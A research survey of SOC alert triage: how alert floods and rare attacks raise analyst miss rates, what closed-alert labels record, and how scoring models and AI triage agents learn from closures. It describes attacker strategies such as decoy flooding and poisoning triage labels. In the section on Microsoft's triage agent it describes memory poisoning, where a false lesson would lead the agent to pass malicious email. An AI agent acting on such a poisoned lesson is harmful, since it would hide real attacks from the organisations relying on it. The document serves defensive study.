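*Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, published by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in *Nature* in 2005, showed that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures of objects, an artificial version of airport baggage screening. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 16 percent when one picture in ten did. When only one in a hundred did, they missed 30 percent, though the tools were no harder to see.

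A flood of harmless alerts lowers the prevalence of real attacks. In the earlier example, 900 decoys cut the share of account-enumeration alerts worth investigating from 10 percent to 1 percent. Wolfe and colleagues tested those same two levels and found that the miss rate nearly doubled at the lower one. An attacker relying on this effect would only need to make real attacks a small enough share of what analysts see, even if the analysts never got tired.

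Later experiments by Wolfe's group, published in 2007, helped to explain the misses. The volunteers had become less willing to answer that a target was there, so misses went up and false alarms went down, but they were no worse at telling pictures with a target from those without. If the same happens in a SOC, analysts in a flood would keep their skill but demand more evidence before escalating. Short bursts of practice, with frequent targets and full feedback, partly corrected the volunteers' reluctance when targets became rare again.

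Sawyer and Hancock brought the question to computer security in *Hacking the Human* (*Human Factors*, 2018). Participants did simulated clerical work, handling 300 emails containing sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1, 5 or 20 percent of the emails (3, 15 or 60 attacks). Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1 percent rate, and accuracy fell along a logarithmic curve as attacks became rarer.

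Sawyer and Hancock called this a "prevalence paradox". The more attacks a filter removes, the rarer the remaining ones become and the worse people get at catching them. They also considered whether someone could deliberately create that condition for an opponent, which is close to the aim of alert flooding. However, their participants handled email, not security alerts. In the rarest condition, each participant saw only three attacks, so individual scores depended on very few decisions.

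It is uncertain how much of this carries over to a SOC, and the differences could make the effect weaker or stronger there. Volunteers in a visual search look at a picture for a few seconds and give one answer, while an analyst can search logs, ask a colleague or reopen the alert. That could help a good deal. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that most misses of rare targets disappeared when volunteers could correct their previous answer, which suggests that many had answered too fast. Wolfe's group had less success with the same remedy. Kersten's analysts could also usually tell from an alert's content that it needed more work, and they spent more effort on it.

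On the other hand, real attacks are much rarer than in any of these experiments. Ndichu and colleagues cite one large SOC in which about 0.01 percent of daily alerts related to true attacks, a hundredth of the lowest rate that Wolfe or Sawyer tested. Analysts also get poor feedback, because a wrongly closed alert may never come to light. Volunteers can adjust when experimenters tell them about their misses, but an analyst who never hears of a miss has good reason to believe that closing that category of alert is safe. The direction of the laboratory result probably holds in a SOC, but we can't infer from a 30 percent miss rate with pictures how many intrusions an analyst would close by mistake.

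### A simulated analyst under attack

Flooding a working SOC as an experiment would be risky, so a mathematical model is one of the few ways to explore the whole sequence. Huang and Zhu, whose definition of informational denial of service appeared earlier, built such a model for the control rooms of industrial plants. It represents the analyst as a set of equations and involves no human subjects. They took the form of the equations from psychology and chose the parameter values partly from earlier studies.

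In the model, an attacker sends a stream of feints and real attacks against different targets. The type and target of each depend only on those of the one before, and the time between them is random. In one of Huang and Zhu's examples, an attacker keeps operators busy by repeatedly trying wrong passwords on a database while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor.

The analyst never sees whether an event is a feint. Each event produces an alert labelled with a category, such as its source and apparent criticality, but the labels are noisy. In the simulations, the source is always correct, but a real attack can be labelled low criticality and a feint high.

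In the model, the scarce resource is the analyst's attention. The analyst inspects one alert at a time, and new arrivals raise stress. Based on the Yerkes–Dodson law, an old finding in psychology, the model assumes that moderate stress does no harm but that efficiency declines once too many alerts arrive during an inspection. Ten minutes of work at half efficiency count as five. If the effective time is less than an alert requires, the analyst returns it to the queue unfinished.

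Huang and Zhu then simplify further to get an exact result. They suppose that alerts arrive at random at an average rate β, that an alert takes a time *d* to resolve, and that the analyst drops the current alert whenever a new one appears. They also suppose that software can hide the next *m* alerts to give the analyst more time. The chance of finishing is then

*p* × e^(−βd) × (1 + βd + (βd)²/2! + … + (βd)^m/m!)

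where *p* is the chance that the analyst can work out the answer at all, given enough time. The rate and the time enter only as the product βd, the average number of new alerts that arrive while the analyst needs to concentrate. This is the "product principle of attention". Suppose that two alerts arrive on average during each inspection and that *p* is 1. With nothing hidden, the analyst finishes about 14 percent of inspections. Hiding the next three raises that to about 86 percent.

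By this principle, doubling the time each alert takes to check does as much harm as doubling the number of alerts. A modest number of alerts that are slow to rule out could therefore overload a team as badly as an obvious burst. Hiding alerts cannot fully solve the problem, because it cannot raise the chance of finishing above *p* and it makes analysts less likely to inspect the hidden alerts.

Huang and Zhu balance these costs with reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and keeps a running estimate of what each one costs. Each time the analyst opens an alert, the software uses its category to decide how many of the next alerts to play down, from none to three, for instance by muting their sound or showing them in a paler color. It learns from how the inspections turn out. They assign $500 to identifying a real attack on the plant's physical equipment, $100 to identifying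 one on its data centers, and a $300 penalty to each alert left unfinished or unopened. They then compute the expected long-run cost, which they call risk.

| Alert that the analyst is inspecting | Risk with no alerts played down | Risk with the learned strategy | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical equipment, low criticality | $1,377 | $1,153 | 16% |
| Physical equipment, high criticality | $1,527 | $1,221 | 20% |
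| Data center, low criticality | $1,378 | $1,154 | 16% |
| Data center, high criticality | $1,620 | $1,358 | 16% |

The headline reduction of up to 20 percent comes from the best of four cases. In all four, the software learned the same strategy, which was to play down the next three alerts, the most it could choose. Under these settings, the gain came from giving the analyst more quiet rather than from telling categories apart.

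Huang and Zhu also describe an "attacker's dilemma". Attacking more often raises the defender's risk, but each event costs the attacker something, so an attacker with a limited budget cannot raise the rate indefinitely. How much this limits the attacker depends on the assumed cost of a feint. When a feint costs half as much as a real attack, the attacker does best with roughly equal numbers of each, and playing down alerts helps the defender. When it costs a tenth as much, more feints are always better for the attacker, and playing down alerts gains nothing once feints exceed 80 percent of events. The second case seems closer to an intruder who sets off alerts by repeating a harmless action inside a network, which takes almost no money or effort. The chance of being noticed would hold such an intruder back, but the model does not include it in the attacker's costs.

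All of these results come from simulations, and the settings are far from those of most SOCs. A new attack or feint arrives every 6 to 15 seconds on average, and the analyst needs 15 to 20 seconds to recognize a real attack. SOC analysts working through a queue do not usually abandon one alert when another arrives. The model's analysts are also "prudent", meaning that they put an alert back when they are unsure, so they never dismiss a real attack as a feint. They fail by leaving investigations unfinished, whereas bulk closure and mislabelling require analysts to close alerts too readily. The model supports the claim that feints can use up attention, but it provides little evidence about whether floods produce wrong labels.

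However, the remedy is also open to poisoning, because its software uses the outcomes of analysts' inspections to learn how much to play down. Huang and Zhu's simulated attacker changes the rate and mix of attacks but never tries to steer that learning. They score each alert by the analyst's response and the alert's category, not by what the alert really was, so the software would credit a wrong dismissal as much as a right one. In real use, a tired analyst who closed a flood of alerts on sight would appear to be coping well, and the software would learn to keep hiding alerts in the same way.

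## What does a closed alert's label actually record?

A disposition records what a SOC decided to do with an alert, which may differ from what happened on the network. This affects how hard disposition poisoning would be. If many labels already reflect habit, policy or a default setting, an attacker would only have to flood the SOC with alerts that get closed the same way, rather than corrupt labels that reliably record what happened.

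### What one SOC's alerts turned out to be

Few SOCs let outsiders study their alerts, but the one at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois did. Its nine staff protect thousands of servers and more than 17,000 users. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, USENIX Security 2024) analyzes 115.6 million alerts that the SOC's network monitoring tool, Zeek, raised between April 2018 and July 2022. The SOC's other tools raised alerts too, so the total was higher.

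Zeek raised about 134,000 alerts a day until August 2020 and about 24,000 a day from December 2020. By the later period the SOC also had software that automatically blocked the addresses behind some alerts, but that still left almost 14,000 alerts a day for nine people. The researchers sorted the later period's 14.4 million alerts by cause.

| Cause | Alerts | Share | How the researchers identified it |
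|---|---|---|---|
| True attack (the attacker got in or did damage) | 1,114 | 0.01% | Matched alerts to the SOC's incident reports |
| Attack attempt (the attacker tried and failed) | 3,948,645 | 27.37% | Took the automatically blocked alerts and removed benign triggers |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.91% | Wrote rules for each alert category with two SOC analysts |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% | Could not confidently determine a cause |

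The 0.01 percent figure is shaky because all 1,114 alerts came from three intrusions, and one of these, a break-in through a misconfigured database, caused 1,101 of them. A different few intrusions could have given a very different share. Zeek also raised no relevant alerts for four of the 11 successful attacks that the SOC recorded over the four years.

The shares for attack attempts and benign triggers are more reliable, but they are minimums because the researchers counted only clear cases. The unknown alerts probably include more of both, and may also include attacks that the SOC missed and strict false positives, which have no row of their own.

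Benign triggers came from several sources. The largest group, 2.7 million, came from security companies that tested the network with the SOC's agreement. About 92 percent of those were related to Log4j, widely used software with a severe flaw that became public in late 2021. About 2.6 million more were notices that logging had failed, unrelated to attacks. Another 1.4 million came from websites that NCSA hosted for partner organizations, because their outside domain names set off a rule meant to catch hijacked machines.

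The Log4j tests resemble dilution, except that no attacker produced the harmless alerts. In early 2022, while real attackers were scanning for the same flaw, hired testers produced about 2.5 million alerts that an analyst could correctly close as harmless. Ordinary security work can therefore produce a flood of correctly labeled harmless alerts about a dangerous technique. Yang and colleagues did not examine whether this made analysts less careful with the real scans.

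Automatic actions also make poor labels. The SOC designed its blocking software to act only on high-confidence signs of an attack, yet 39 percent of the alerts the software handled were benign triggers. The address it blocked on the most days, 573, belonged to an undocumented scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the software.

### Failed attacks and innocent triggers as label noise

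Yang and colleagues argue that attack attempts and benign triggers act as label noise for any system that learns to detect true attacks. Both look malicious, so labeling them benign would be misleading. But neither does any damage, so a model that learned to treat them as malicious might raise even more unneeded alerts. Researchers could remove both before training, but they would then have to remove them from live alerts as well. At NCSA, identifying the benign triggers took extensive manual work, and almost a quarter of the alerts still had no clear cause.

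Yang and colleagues argue this point but did not train a model on such labels to measure the harm. They also assigned the categories themselves, after the fact, so their figures do not show how the SOC's analysts had closed the alerts. Even so, analysts whose menu has no option for failed attacks may label them inconsistently. One might choose true positive because the activity was malicious, while another might choose benign positive because the attack failed.

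A label can also be reasonable when an analyst assigns it but turn out to be misleading later. About a month before the database break-in, the intruder's address scanned at least 175 of NCSA's machines, including the one it later compromised. The scans took place on five separate days and set off five alerts. An analyst who closed those alerts as failed scans would have described the outcome correctly, but a model trained on those labels would have learned nothing about the intrusion that followed.

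SOCs often learn what happened in an attack much later. For the 28 NCSA attacks since 2016 with usable dates, the investigation after the attack took 53 days on average, and the longest took 253. An analyst who closes an alert on its first day labels it long before such an investigation could correct the label.

### Organizations that give every incident the same grade

The largest public collection of dispositions is Microsoft's GUIDE dataset, which Freitas, Kalajdjieski and colleagues (2024) released in *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security*. It contains about a million incidents, which are groups of related alerts, from 6,100 organizations over two weeks. Customers' own analysts graded each incident as a true positive, benign positive or false positive. Freitas and colleagues call these grades "ground truth", the usual machine learning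 term for the correct answers that a model learns from.

They also give reasons to doubt that the grades are consistent. There is no standard definition of a benign positive, so SOCs, and analysts within the same SOC, apply the grade differently. Analysts also leave some kinds of incident ungraded, so the graded ones are not a representative sample. When an incident had conflicting grades, Microsoft's process for training its own triage model kept the most common one and treated ties as true positives. An alert from a real attack could therefore end up under a benign grade if the software had grouped it with several harmless ones.

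Liu and Wang (2026), in *HESP*, turned to GUIDE for real data on which to test their system, which guides small language models through alert investigations. They reported in September 2026 that, in GUIDE's training portion of 707,108 incidents from 5,340 organizations, the best single clue to an incident's grade was which organization had graded it.

They measured this with entropy, the average uncertainty about an outcome, in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit. Three equally likely grades would have about 1.58 bits, and the grades in GUIDE had 1.50, so they were almost as hard to guess as possible. Knowing the organization removed 1.03 of those bits, leaving 0.47, which is about the uncertainty of a coin that lands heads nine times out of ten.

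Several large organizations in the GUIDE dataset gave all their incidents the same grade. For other organizations, Liu and Wang could predict a grade with 91 percent accuracy from how the organization had previously graded alerts from the same detector. None of the clues they tried predicted grades across organizations better than always guessing the most common grade. They concluded that the grades reflect each organization's policy and paused their plan to use GUIDE.

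Bulk closure would produce this pattern. An analyst who clears a week's incidents in one action gives them all the same grade, and an organization that did this every week would look just like the large ones that Liu and Wang found. A rule that closes everything automatically would have the same effect, as would staff who pick the first item on a compulsory menu because nobody reads the answer. Liu and Wang do not mention bulk closure, and GUIDE cannot settle the question because it records when each alert was created, with noise added for privacy, but not when it was closed.

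Some of the 1.03 bits probably also reflect real differences between organizations, which run different tools and face different threats. A firm with one noisy detector, for example, might correctly grade nearly all its incidents as false positives. This explanation is less plausible for a large organization that gives every incident the same grade. Whatever the cause, that grade carries no information about any particular incident, because a real intrusion would have received it too.

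The 91 percent figure is also ambiguous. If a detector fires on the same harmless backup job every night, its alerts should get the same grade each time, so consistent grading can be accurate. It can also reflect the habit that Kersten's junior analysts showed when they relied on memory. If a dataset stores only the final grades, researchers can't use it to tell the two apart.

### Labels that nobody chose

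Some labels are assigned by default. At Sophos, an alert that analysts leave out of an investigation is immediately labeled benign. Turcotte and colleagues report that over six months, analysts placed 161,886 of 1,202,868 customer alerts, or about 13 percent, in investigations. The other 1.04 million were labeled benign without anyone having to state that the activity was harmless.

According to Turcotte and colleagues, analysts mainly assess whether an alert matters enough to belong in an investigation. "Benign" at Sophos therefore means roughly "not worth investigating". It can cover a routine backup or a real attack that failed, if analysts saw nothing to follow up. Alerts that enter an investigation generally receive their label only after someone has reviewed them and dealt with the incident, so malicious labels involve much more work than benign ones.

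The default is reasonable for Sophos's purpose. No provider could investigate a million alerts in six months, and most of them are probably harmless. Sophos also wanted to predict whether analysts would place an alert in an investigation, and the label is correct by definition for that prediction. It becomes misleading when someone treats it as evidence that no attack took place.

A default like this also labels every alert in a burst as benign unless an analyst includes it in an investigation. The Sophos data contains days with large spikes, often caused by misconfigured rules or by software that failed to remove duplicates. If analysts left those alerts out of investigations, as seems likely for obvious errors, they were all recorded as benign. An attacker's flood would be recorded the same way. Splunk's default of "Undetermined" is safer in this respect because it shows that nobody has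 decided.

### Correct detections that users took for errors

In 2023, people dismissed correct detections of a serious attack as false positives, sometimes publicly. The attack came through the desktop app of 3CX, a maker of phone and video-calling software with more than 600,000 customers. Hackers tied to the North Korean government had broken into 3CX's build system and added malicious code to official releases. MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2025) dates the campaign from late 2022 and describes follow-up attacks on victims in defense and cryptocurrency. Customers had little reason to suspect the app, because it came from their usual supplier with a valid digital signature.

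SentinelOne (2023), a company whose software detects attacks on individual computers, reported that its detections of 3CX's app began to spike on March 22. The software detected the app by its behavior and quarantined the installers by default. The journalist Dan Goodin (2023), in *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action*, reconstructed the customers' side from a thread on 3CX's forum.

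On March 22 a customer posted SentinelOne's reasons for flagging the app, which included code injected into another process's memory, and asked whether anyone else was seeing this. Others reported the same warnings. Users soon blamed a glitch in SentinelOne's product and created exceptions so the app could run. Six days after the first post, one user who had also created an exception wrote, "I do not like defaulting to trust in the current security landscape". A member of 3CX's support team recommended contacting SentinelOne. About a day later, security companies announced that the app was malicious.

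Field Effect's *3CX Supply Chain Compromise* (2023), a security company's summary, also notes that people initially thought the detections were false positives. The technology news site TechTarget reported that SentinelOne's product had blocked the 3CX app for about a week, and that forum moderators appeared to attribute the warnings to a SentinelOne error. Sophos and ESET products had flagged the app too.

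Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes how customers reacted when the company's product also blocked the app. It is a promotional article published almost three years later, so its praise for the product deserves some skepticism, but its account of the customers is more useful. One wrote, "You demolished my call center", and some organizations overrode the block because they thought their business needs outweighed the risk. The company's own researchers took almost a day to work out why their software had stopped a signed update from a trusted supplier. A tier-1 analyst with a full queue would rarely have that long.

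None of these accounts reports how many customers dismissed the warnings, and none describes an alert flood or a model trained on the mistaken labels. The forum users may also have been IT administrators rather than SOC analysts. The attackers relied on people's trust in the software. The case is good evidence only that people can see a correct detection and the reasons for it, and still treat it as a false positive when acting on it would mean a day without phones.

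The 3CX mistake came to light within about a week, so any SOC that had closed such alerts as false positives could correct the labels. But most wrong closures never get a public announcement. The exceptions that let the app run despite the detection did more damage than a wrong label alone would have.

### What the stored label leaves out

To separate careful closures from careless ones, a reviewer would want to know how long the analyst spent, what evidence they checked, and whether the decision covered one alert or hundreds. GUIDE contains none of this. Its 45 columns include one for the grade and two for any action taken in response. The others mostly describe the alert and the things involved in it, such as files, accounts and internet addresses. No column identifies who graded the incident or whether the grader was a person.

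GUIDE is an anonymized extract, and Microsoft may store more internally. SOC products can hold more than a label, such as an analyst's comments in Sentinel. Sophos's record links each alert to any investigation it entered, but for the million alerts that never entered one, a reviewer has little more than the default label.

In the earlier example of mislabelling, an analyst took a few seconds to close 300 enumeration alerts at once, including one from an intruder. A colleague who spent an hour on each of 300 harmless alerts would record the same label for each. The label doesn't show how much work went into it, so anyone working only from the labels would have to give both sets equal weight.

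The missing information can be hard to recover later. To reduce the number of alerts, NCSA's monitoring tool merges many scans from one address into a single alert and omits the list of machines scanned. Yang and colleagues could identify the target in only 52 percent of the later period's alerts. By searching the network's connection logs, they raised the number of known targets from about 18,000 to 69,000. Those logs are so large that the SOC can keep them for only two years, after which a reviewer who doubts the label on a scanning alert may have nothing to check it against.

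## How do scoring models and security copilots learn from closed alerts?

A bad label does little harm until a product learns from it. Some products never learn from closed alerts, and the others do so in four ways.

Some tools keep a running tally of how analysts closed recent alerts and feed it into the score of the next one. Others use a model that the vendor regularly retrains on past closures. Some AI agents have a memory of short written lessons, which an analyst has to add deliberately. Some tools check each new alert against a list of known false positives, which analysts maintain by hand.

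These differences determine how exposed a product is to an alert flood. A bulk closure can shift a tally within minutes and a retrained model within days, but it doesn't change a lesson or a list unless someone writes a new entry.

### Running tallies

The best-documented example is AACT, a Sophos system that predicts whether an analyst would place an alert in an investigation. Turcotte and colleagues built it on the assumption that analysts will treat an alert much as they treated similar ones.

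Two alerts count as similar if they belong to the same category, or if they share an entity, such as an account or a machine, at the same customer. For Sophos's own detectors, the category is the detector plus the rule that fired. Alerts from other companies' products often lack that information, so the software uses the alert's title with any names removed. Six months of alerts fell into 4,002 categories. All alerts from one rule share a record, so closing a harmless enumeration alert from a domain controller counts toward the score of an enumeration alert caused by an intruder.

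For each category, the software computes an investigation rate:

investigation rate = alerts that analysts put in an investigation ÷ all alerts that analysts resolved

It does this over the past 1, 7 and 30 days, both for the customer's own alerts and for alerts from all customers. It does the same for the share of alerts that analysts labeled malicious. Turcotte and colleagues also tried a 60-day window but dropped it because its figures closely tracked the 30-day ones.

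The short windows reflect what is happening now, and the long ones reflect what is normal for the customer. Suppose a customer's network scanner constantly sets off one rule, and analysts investigated 3 percent of the rule's alerts over the past month. If they have investigated six of the eight that arrived today, the one-day rate is 75 percent, and the next alert can score high despite the low monthly rate.

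Each entity in an alert also has its own rates, based on every alert that involved it, regardless of category. The software uses only the highest of these, because experts told the researchers that one entity with recent investigations was reason enough to look. If analysts investigated an account yesterday, its next alert can therefore score higher, even if it comes from a rule whose alerts analysts usually dismiss.

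Eighteen of the model's 29 inputs are rates of past decisions. The others include the number of alerts in the category that day, the share that analysts have resolved so far, and the time since the category last appeared. Four describe the alert itself, such as how many entities it lists. Turcotte and colleagues left out specific addresses, accounts and file names because an address can be malicious one week and harmless the next, so a model that had memorized addresses would need frequent retraining. The tallies change instead, so AACT's scores can follow analysts' behavior from hour to hour while the model stays the same.

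AACT therefore has little information about categories that are new to a customer. It sets their rate to 0, the same as for a category that analysts have always dismissed, so the model has to use its other inputs to tell the two apart. Turcotte and colleagues suggest that starting from a reasonable statistical guess might be more principled.

AACT scores each alert from 0 to 1 with a gradient-boosting classifier, which adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Turcotte and colleagues trained and tested the model on 474,034 alerts, always testing on newer alerts than it was trained on. They first removed 728,834 alerts that AACT had closed, so that the model would not learn from its own output. The model flagged 78 percent of the alerts that analysts had investigated, and analysts had investigated 79 percent of the alerts it flagged.

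AACT's scores depend mostly on how analysts treated similar alerts. The customer's own investigation rates for the alert's category had the most influence, and ranking alerts only by the category's 30-day investigation rate across all customers also worked reasonably well. On a public dataset of simulated attacks, AACT wrongly dismissed 9.0 percent of the attack alerts. A similar single-rate ranking, set to remove the same share of alerts, wrongly dismissed 12.4 percent.

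Alerts that AACT doesn't close go to analysts with a score out of 10 and the main reasons for it. A database updates the tallies within five minutes of a closure. Triage takes between 1 and 16 minutes for 90 percent of Sophos's alerts, so a closure usually starts to affect new scores within about 20 minutes of the original alert, and it can keep affecting them for up to 30 days.

Over six months, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61 percent of them, or roughly 1.9 million, before they reached an analyst's queue. Turcotte and colleagues estimated its false-negative rate, the rate at which it closed alerts that deserved an investigation, by sending analysts a sample of the alerts it would have closed. The estimate was 1.36 percent, which they calculated to be less than one wrong closure per customer per week.

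That rate measures disagreement with analysts, which can differ from the rate of missed attacks. If analysts wrongly believed a category was harmless, they would probably dismiss a sampled alert from it too, and AACT's closure would count as correct.

In all but two cases, the event behind a wrongly closed alert also set off other alerts, which AACT handled correctly. AACT missed the other two security events entirely, and Turcotte and colleagues traced both misses to alerts that analysts had mislabeled. There were only two such misses in six months, and nobody caused them on purpose, but they show that wrong labels can make a working triage system miss a real event.

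Sophos usually learns of mislabeled alerts from customers and corrects them before it next trains the model. Until someone corrects a wrong label, it counts in the tallies and can distort live scores. Turcotte and colleagues list this as a limitation, although they rate the risk of deliberate manipulation as low.

### Weekly training on customers' grades

Microsoft's Copilot Guided Response, launched in April 2024, used closures as training labels. When its developers described the system, they also released GUIDE, the dataset of customers' grades discussed earlier. According to Freitas and Gharib, the software trained a new model every week in each geographic region on incidents that customers' analysts had graded. Each incident's record included the organization, detector, product, category and severity, along with 67 numerical measures. Each model was a random forest, in which many decision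 trees vote on the answer.

Every 15 minutes, the model suggested grades for new and updated incidents. Microsoft showed customers a suggestion only when the model was confident enough to be right about 90 percent of the time, which limited suggestions to 41 percent of incidents. Unlike with AACT, analysts still made the decision.

A closure could take up to a week to reach this model, which served a whole region of up to 50,000 organizations. Freitas and Gharib included the organization's identity as an input to capture the habits of individual SOCs, so the model could treat organizations differently. Their choice fits Liu and Wang's later finding that the organization was the best single predictor of a grade in GUIDE. It also suggests that a flood at one organization would mostly affect the suggestions that organization received.

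The software kept at most 1,000 incidents, chosen at random, for each combination of detectors and grade. Freitas and Gharib set this limit to save memory, but it also reduces the effect of a flood. If a region already had well over 1,000 false positives from the account-enumeration rule, another 900 would change almost nothing. The limit helps much less with a rare pattern, where 900 decoys could vastly outnumber a few dozen true positives and still fall below the limit.

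Freitas and Gharib say the model rarely grades a real attack as harmless, and they give a rate of 2.4 percent of all 9,160 incidents in a test in one region. Analysts had graded 1,149 of those incidents as true positives, and the model marked 220 of these, or 19 percent, as benign positives or false positives. The 2.4 percent figure therefore makes the model look safer than it was, although the confidence threshold would probably have kept some of the wrong suggestions from customers.

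Analysts also saw past closures directly. Beside a new incident, the product showed up to five similar ones from the same organization's past 180 days, favoring those raised by the same detectors. An unsure analyst could see how colleagues had handled them. After an alert flood, all five might well have been dismissed.

### A ranking that ignores closures

Microsoft's newer system for ranking incidents in Defender, announced in November 2025, doesn't use closures. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) explains how it ranks a SOC's open incidents by urgency. The researchers chose not to depend on signals from SOCs' daily work, which they considered sparse, biased and a poor measure of urgency. A grade is a poor measure of urgency because a real attack can still be minor.

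The system adapts BM25, a formula that search engines use to rank documents. It breaks each incident into components, such as the detector that fired, the attack technique, the severity and whether a critical machine was involved. Each component adds to the incident's score in proportion to its rarity:

rarity = log((N + 1) ÷ (n + 1))

N is the number of incidents in the region over the past 30 days, across all customers, and n is the number of those incidents that contain the component. Microsoft's security researchers can also adjust a component's weight by hand, mainly to reduce the influence of noisy components.

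Analysts' decisions do not enter this formula, so the system learns nothing from the alerts a SOC closes. But a flood could still lower a score by making a component more common. Suppose a component appears in 1,000 of a region's million incidents, and an attacker causes 9,000 more that contain it. With natural logarithms, its rarity falls by about a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, for every customer in the region.

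That would take a lot of noise, because the formula counts incidents rather than alerts. Freitas and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Microsoft monitors for sudden changes in how common a component is, and can restore an earlier version of the model if it finds something suspicious.

An attacker might repeat one signal within an incident to push a decoy up the queue, but the formula also limits this gain. In an incident of average size, ten copies of a component add 2.5 times as much as one copy, and no number of copies can add more than three times as much.

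Experts reviewed the queues of 1,000 organizations without seeing the system's ranking. Their choices matched 92.8 percent of the incidents in its top ten, compared with 52.1 percent when the researchers sorted the same queues by severity. Customers kept the system's order in 97.4 percent of sessions, so an incident near the bottom may wait a long time before anyone looks at it.

Freitas and colleagues have built a feature that would let analysts ask to see a component more or less often, but Microsoft hasn't enabled it. Six consecutive requests to see a component less often would halve its weight for that customer, and further requests would have no effect. If Microsoft enables the feature, the ranking will start to learn from customers' deliberate requests, but not from the alerts they close.

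### Lessons that analysts write

Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent stores written lessons in memory. At first, the agent judged emails that employees reported as suspicious. Microsoft announced its extension to identity and cloud alerts at the 2026 RSA security conference.

An analyst who disagrees with the agent can change the classification and type in a reason. Defender records the saved change for auditing, but the agent learns from it only if the analyst also selects "Use this feedback to teach the agent". The software then turns the comment into a lesson, shows a preview, and checks that the lesson is relevant and does not conflict with earlier ones. Once the analyst saves the lesson, the agent uses it as evidence when it judges similar alerts.

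Microsoft accepts only one piece of feedback per alert, and an analyst's written feedback on identity or cloud alerts does not change the agent's later verdicts. Closing 300 reported emails in bulk does not change the agent's memory either.

The steps were the same when the agent handled only phishing, according to Microsoft's documentation for that version. *Announcing Public Preview* (cristinadagamah, 2025), a marketing post on Microsoft's Defender blog, claimed more loosely that the agent becomes more accurate "with every interaction". The documentation is the better guide because it specifies which button an analyst must press.

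The difference matters particularly for reported emails, because the same blog post estimates that more than 90 percent of them are harmless in most organizations. An agent that learned from every closure would receive mostly "harmless" labels even without an attacker's interference.

A wrong lesson can still do damage. Microsoft's FAQ about the agents gives an example of a useful lesson: emails from hrtools.com come from the company's HR training vendor, so the agent should not flag them unless a link leads to malware. Anyone who could get a false lesson like this into the agent's memory would gain a lasting advantage. Microsoft calls this danger memory poisoning and relies on administrators to decide who may teach the agent. Administrators can also review lessons later and reject bad ones.

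A flood of alerts might lead to a bad lesson even if no intruder touches the memory. An analyst tired of one type of harmless email has a good reason to write a lesson about it, and a single broad lesson could affect as many later alerts as hundreds of closures would in a system that tallies them. Microsoft warns against vague or sweeping feedback, such as saying that an email is legitimate if its subject line has a positive tone. The preview and the checks give the analyst a chance to reconsider, but a lesson can be clear, relevant and consistent with earlier ones and still be wrong.

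Microsoft's agent for insider-risk alerts, which concern possible misconduct by an organization's own staff, learned even less from its users when it was released in late 2025. According to Microsoft's *Data security alert triage agent generally available*, users could report alerts it had miscategorized, but this feedback went to Microsoft and not into the agent's memory.

The research system REFINE learns from ordinary closures, so a week of careless dismissals could change how its agent judges alerts. Using a language-model agent therefore doesn't protect a product from disposition poisoning. Microsoft's agent is less exposed because it learns only after someone takes deliberate action.

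Microsoft's agent also resolves email alerts as false positives, and Defender stores those labels alongside the ones analysts chose. If a vendor trained a scoring model on these labels without separating them, it would partly learn from another AI system's judgments.

### Lists of known false positives

*WARDEN*, Zane's 2026 master's thesis at Ca' Foscari University of Venice, describes an agent that checks a list of known false positives before it investigates anything. Zane built it for the SOC of a company that monitors customers' networks. When analysts there confirm that a recurring alert is harmless, they can add it to the list as a pattern, which combines the number of the rule that fired with details that stay the same each time, such as a file path, process name or source address.

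If a new alert matches a pattern closely enough, WARDEN closes it immediately without using a language model. If the match is weaker, a small language-model check decides whether the pattern applies. All other alerts get a full investigation, in which an AI agent searches the logs and writes a verdict. A second agent challenges that verdict if the alert is severe or the evidence is unclear.

Zane tested WARDEN on 60 real alerts between May 7 and June 20, 2026. WARDEN used the list to close nine of them (15 percent) automatically, in about a tenth of a second each, and analysts approved of all nine closures. The other 51 went through full investigations, which took three to five minutes on average, depending on whether the second agent stepped in. These investigations found another 11 false positives, which the 15 percent does not include.

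The 15 percent is a poor guide to how much a list would save in an ordinary queue, because analysts chose which alerts to submit. Zane wrote that they used the tool mostly for ambiguous cases, so they probably had less reason to submit the repetitive alerts that a list handles best. The share might be higher if every alert went through the system. Nine closures are also too few to show how often a list like this closes an alert about a real attack.

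Dilution wouldn't work on such a list, because nine hundred closed decoys leave it unchanged until an analyst adds a pattern, and one closed alert is enough reason to add one. The danger comes after a pattern is added, because WARDEN then decides on a close match without looking at any other evidence. A tally-based score, by contrast, can still rise if an alert involves an account that analysts recently investigated.

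Zane acknowledges part of this problem. Because the list ignores context, it treats a system process that is harmless on a workday as harmless on a weekend too, when it may be a sign of an attack. The exceptions that analysts write in Sentinel have the same weakness, but they expire by default.

Analysts can also rate WARDEN's verdicts, and they approved of 54 of the 60. For now the ratings don't affect the list or the agent's instructions. Zane proposes using them to update both, which would save analysts some work. It would also create a new way for quick judgements to cause automatic closures, unless a person still had to approve each change.

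### Learning from other customers' closures

Some of these systems learn only from the organization they serve, while others pool information from many.

| System | What an ordinary closure changes | How soon | Whose information it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophos AACT | Tallies behind each score, and later the training data | Within 5 minutes for the tallies | The customer's own closures, plus those of all customers |
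| Microsoft Copilot Guided Response (2024) | Training data for the next model | Up to a week | Closures by all customers in a region |
| Microsoft Defender incident ranking (2026) | Nothing | Never | How common components are across a region, but no closures |
| Microsoft Security Alert Triage Agent | Nothing, unless an analyst teaches a lesson about an email alert | When the analyst saves the lesson | Lessons from the customer's own staff |
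| WARDEN | Nothing, unless an analyst adds a pattern | When the analyst adds it | Patterns from the provider's analysts |

Other large vendors also advertise learning across customers, but give less detail. Techzine, a technology news site, reports that SentinelOne's Purple AI includes a Global Alert Similarity score, which compares an alert with the results of other customers worldwide. A high score means that other customers also saw a threat. IBM's *AI-enhanced triage and detection* advertises software that closes or escalates alerts from Amazon's cloud services, using machine learning "honed globally across all our customers".

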